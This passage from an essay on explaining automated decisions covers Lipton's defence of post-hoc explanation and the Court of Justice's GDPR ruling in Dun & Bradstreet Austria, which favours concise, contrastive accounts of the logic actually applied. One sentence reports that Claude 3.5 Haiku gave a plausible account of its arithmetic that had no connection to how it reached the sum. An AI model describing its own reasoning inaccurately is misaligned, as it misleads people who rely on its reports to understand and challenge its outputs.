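Lipton questions whether an explanation must reveal a mechanism. People explain their decisions without being expected to describe what their neurons did, and the way they reach a decision may be separate from the way they explain it. He argues that if people count as interpretable, it is in this post-hoc sense, so it would be odd to reject every post-hoc account of a machine.

He also recognises that people's explanations can mislead, and cites evidence that colleges have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when this disguised racial or gender discrimination. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one was harmless by comparison, but it was just as plausible and as unconnected with how the model had reached the sum. People find post-hoc explanations useful in ordinary life, but that is a poor argument for accepting them where someone has a motive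 to mislead, or where a person needs to challenge a decision.

### What EU law requires

Courts have to decide what counts as an explanation even though philosophers still disagree about it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice considered what that means in practice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

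A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that decision. CK challenged them before the Vienna administrative court, which had to work out what explanation the firm had to give her.

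That court appointed an expert, who recommended something close to a full display. The expert said the firm should disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The firm should also list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

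The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

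The GDPR also gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. Lipton had made a similar point in 2016, when the regulation was new. He wrote that if people are to contest decisions, explanations must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if those claims are false. He noted that interpretability research had barely considered this.

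The judgment's suggestion is close to a contrastive explanation. Ana's lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with a guarantor, or with a clean record and her present income. She could understand that without seeing the tree, and could challenge it if the lender had her record wrong. The Court rejected the "mere" communication of a complex formula, so a lender with an ensemble of 500 trees could not meet its duty by printing them. A rule as short as the one Ana's lender uses might well pass if the lender stated it in plain words.

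The phrase "actually applied" seems hard to reconcile with presenting a surrogate model's reasons as the real ones, although the judgment does not discuss surrogates. It does require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its real assessment differed from the favourable score it had given CK.

The Court did not say that every explanation must be contrastive, or how a company should choose when many changes would reverse a decision. Someone who is negative on all 21 of the clinic's tests could get a "yes" by changing any eleven of them, and a list of all 352,716 combinations would be no more intelligible than the tree. A company could pick whichever combination suits it. Pictures may help, since one of the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, recommends clear and plain language and "additionally, where appropriate, visualisation".

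The full formula can still matter when a company claims that the information it owes a customer contains trade secrets. The Court of Justice requires the company to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.
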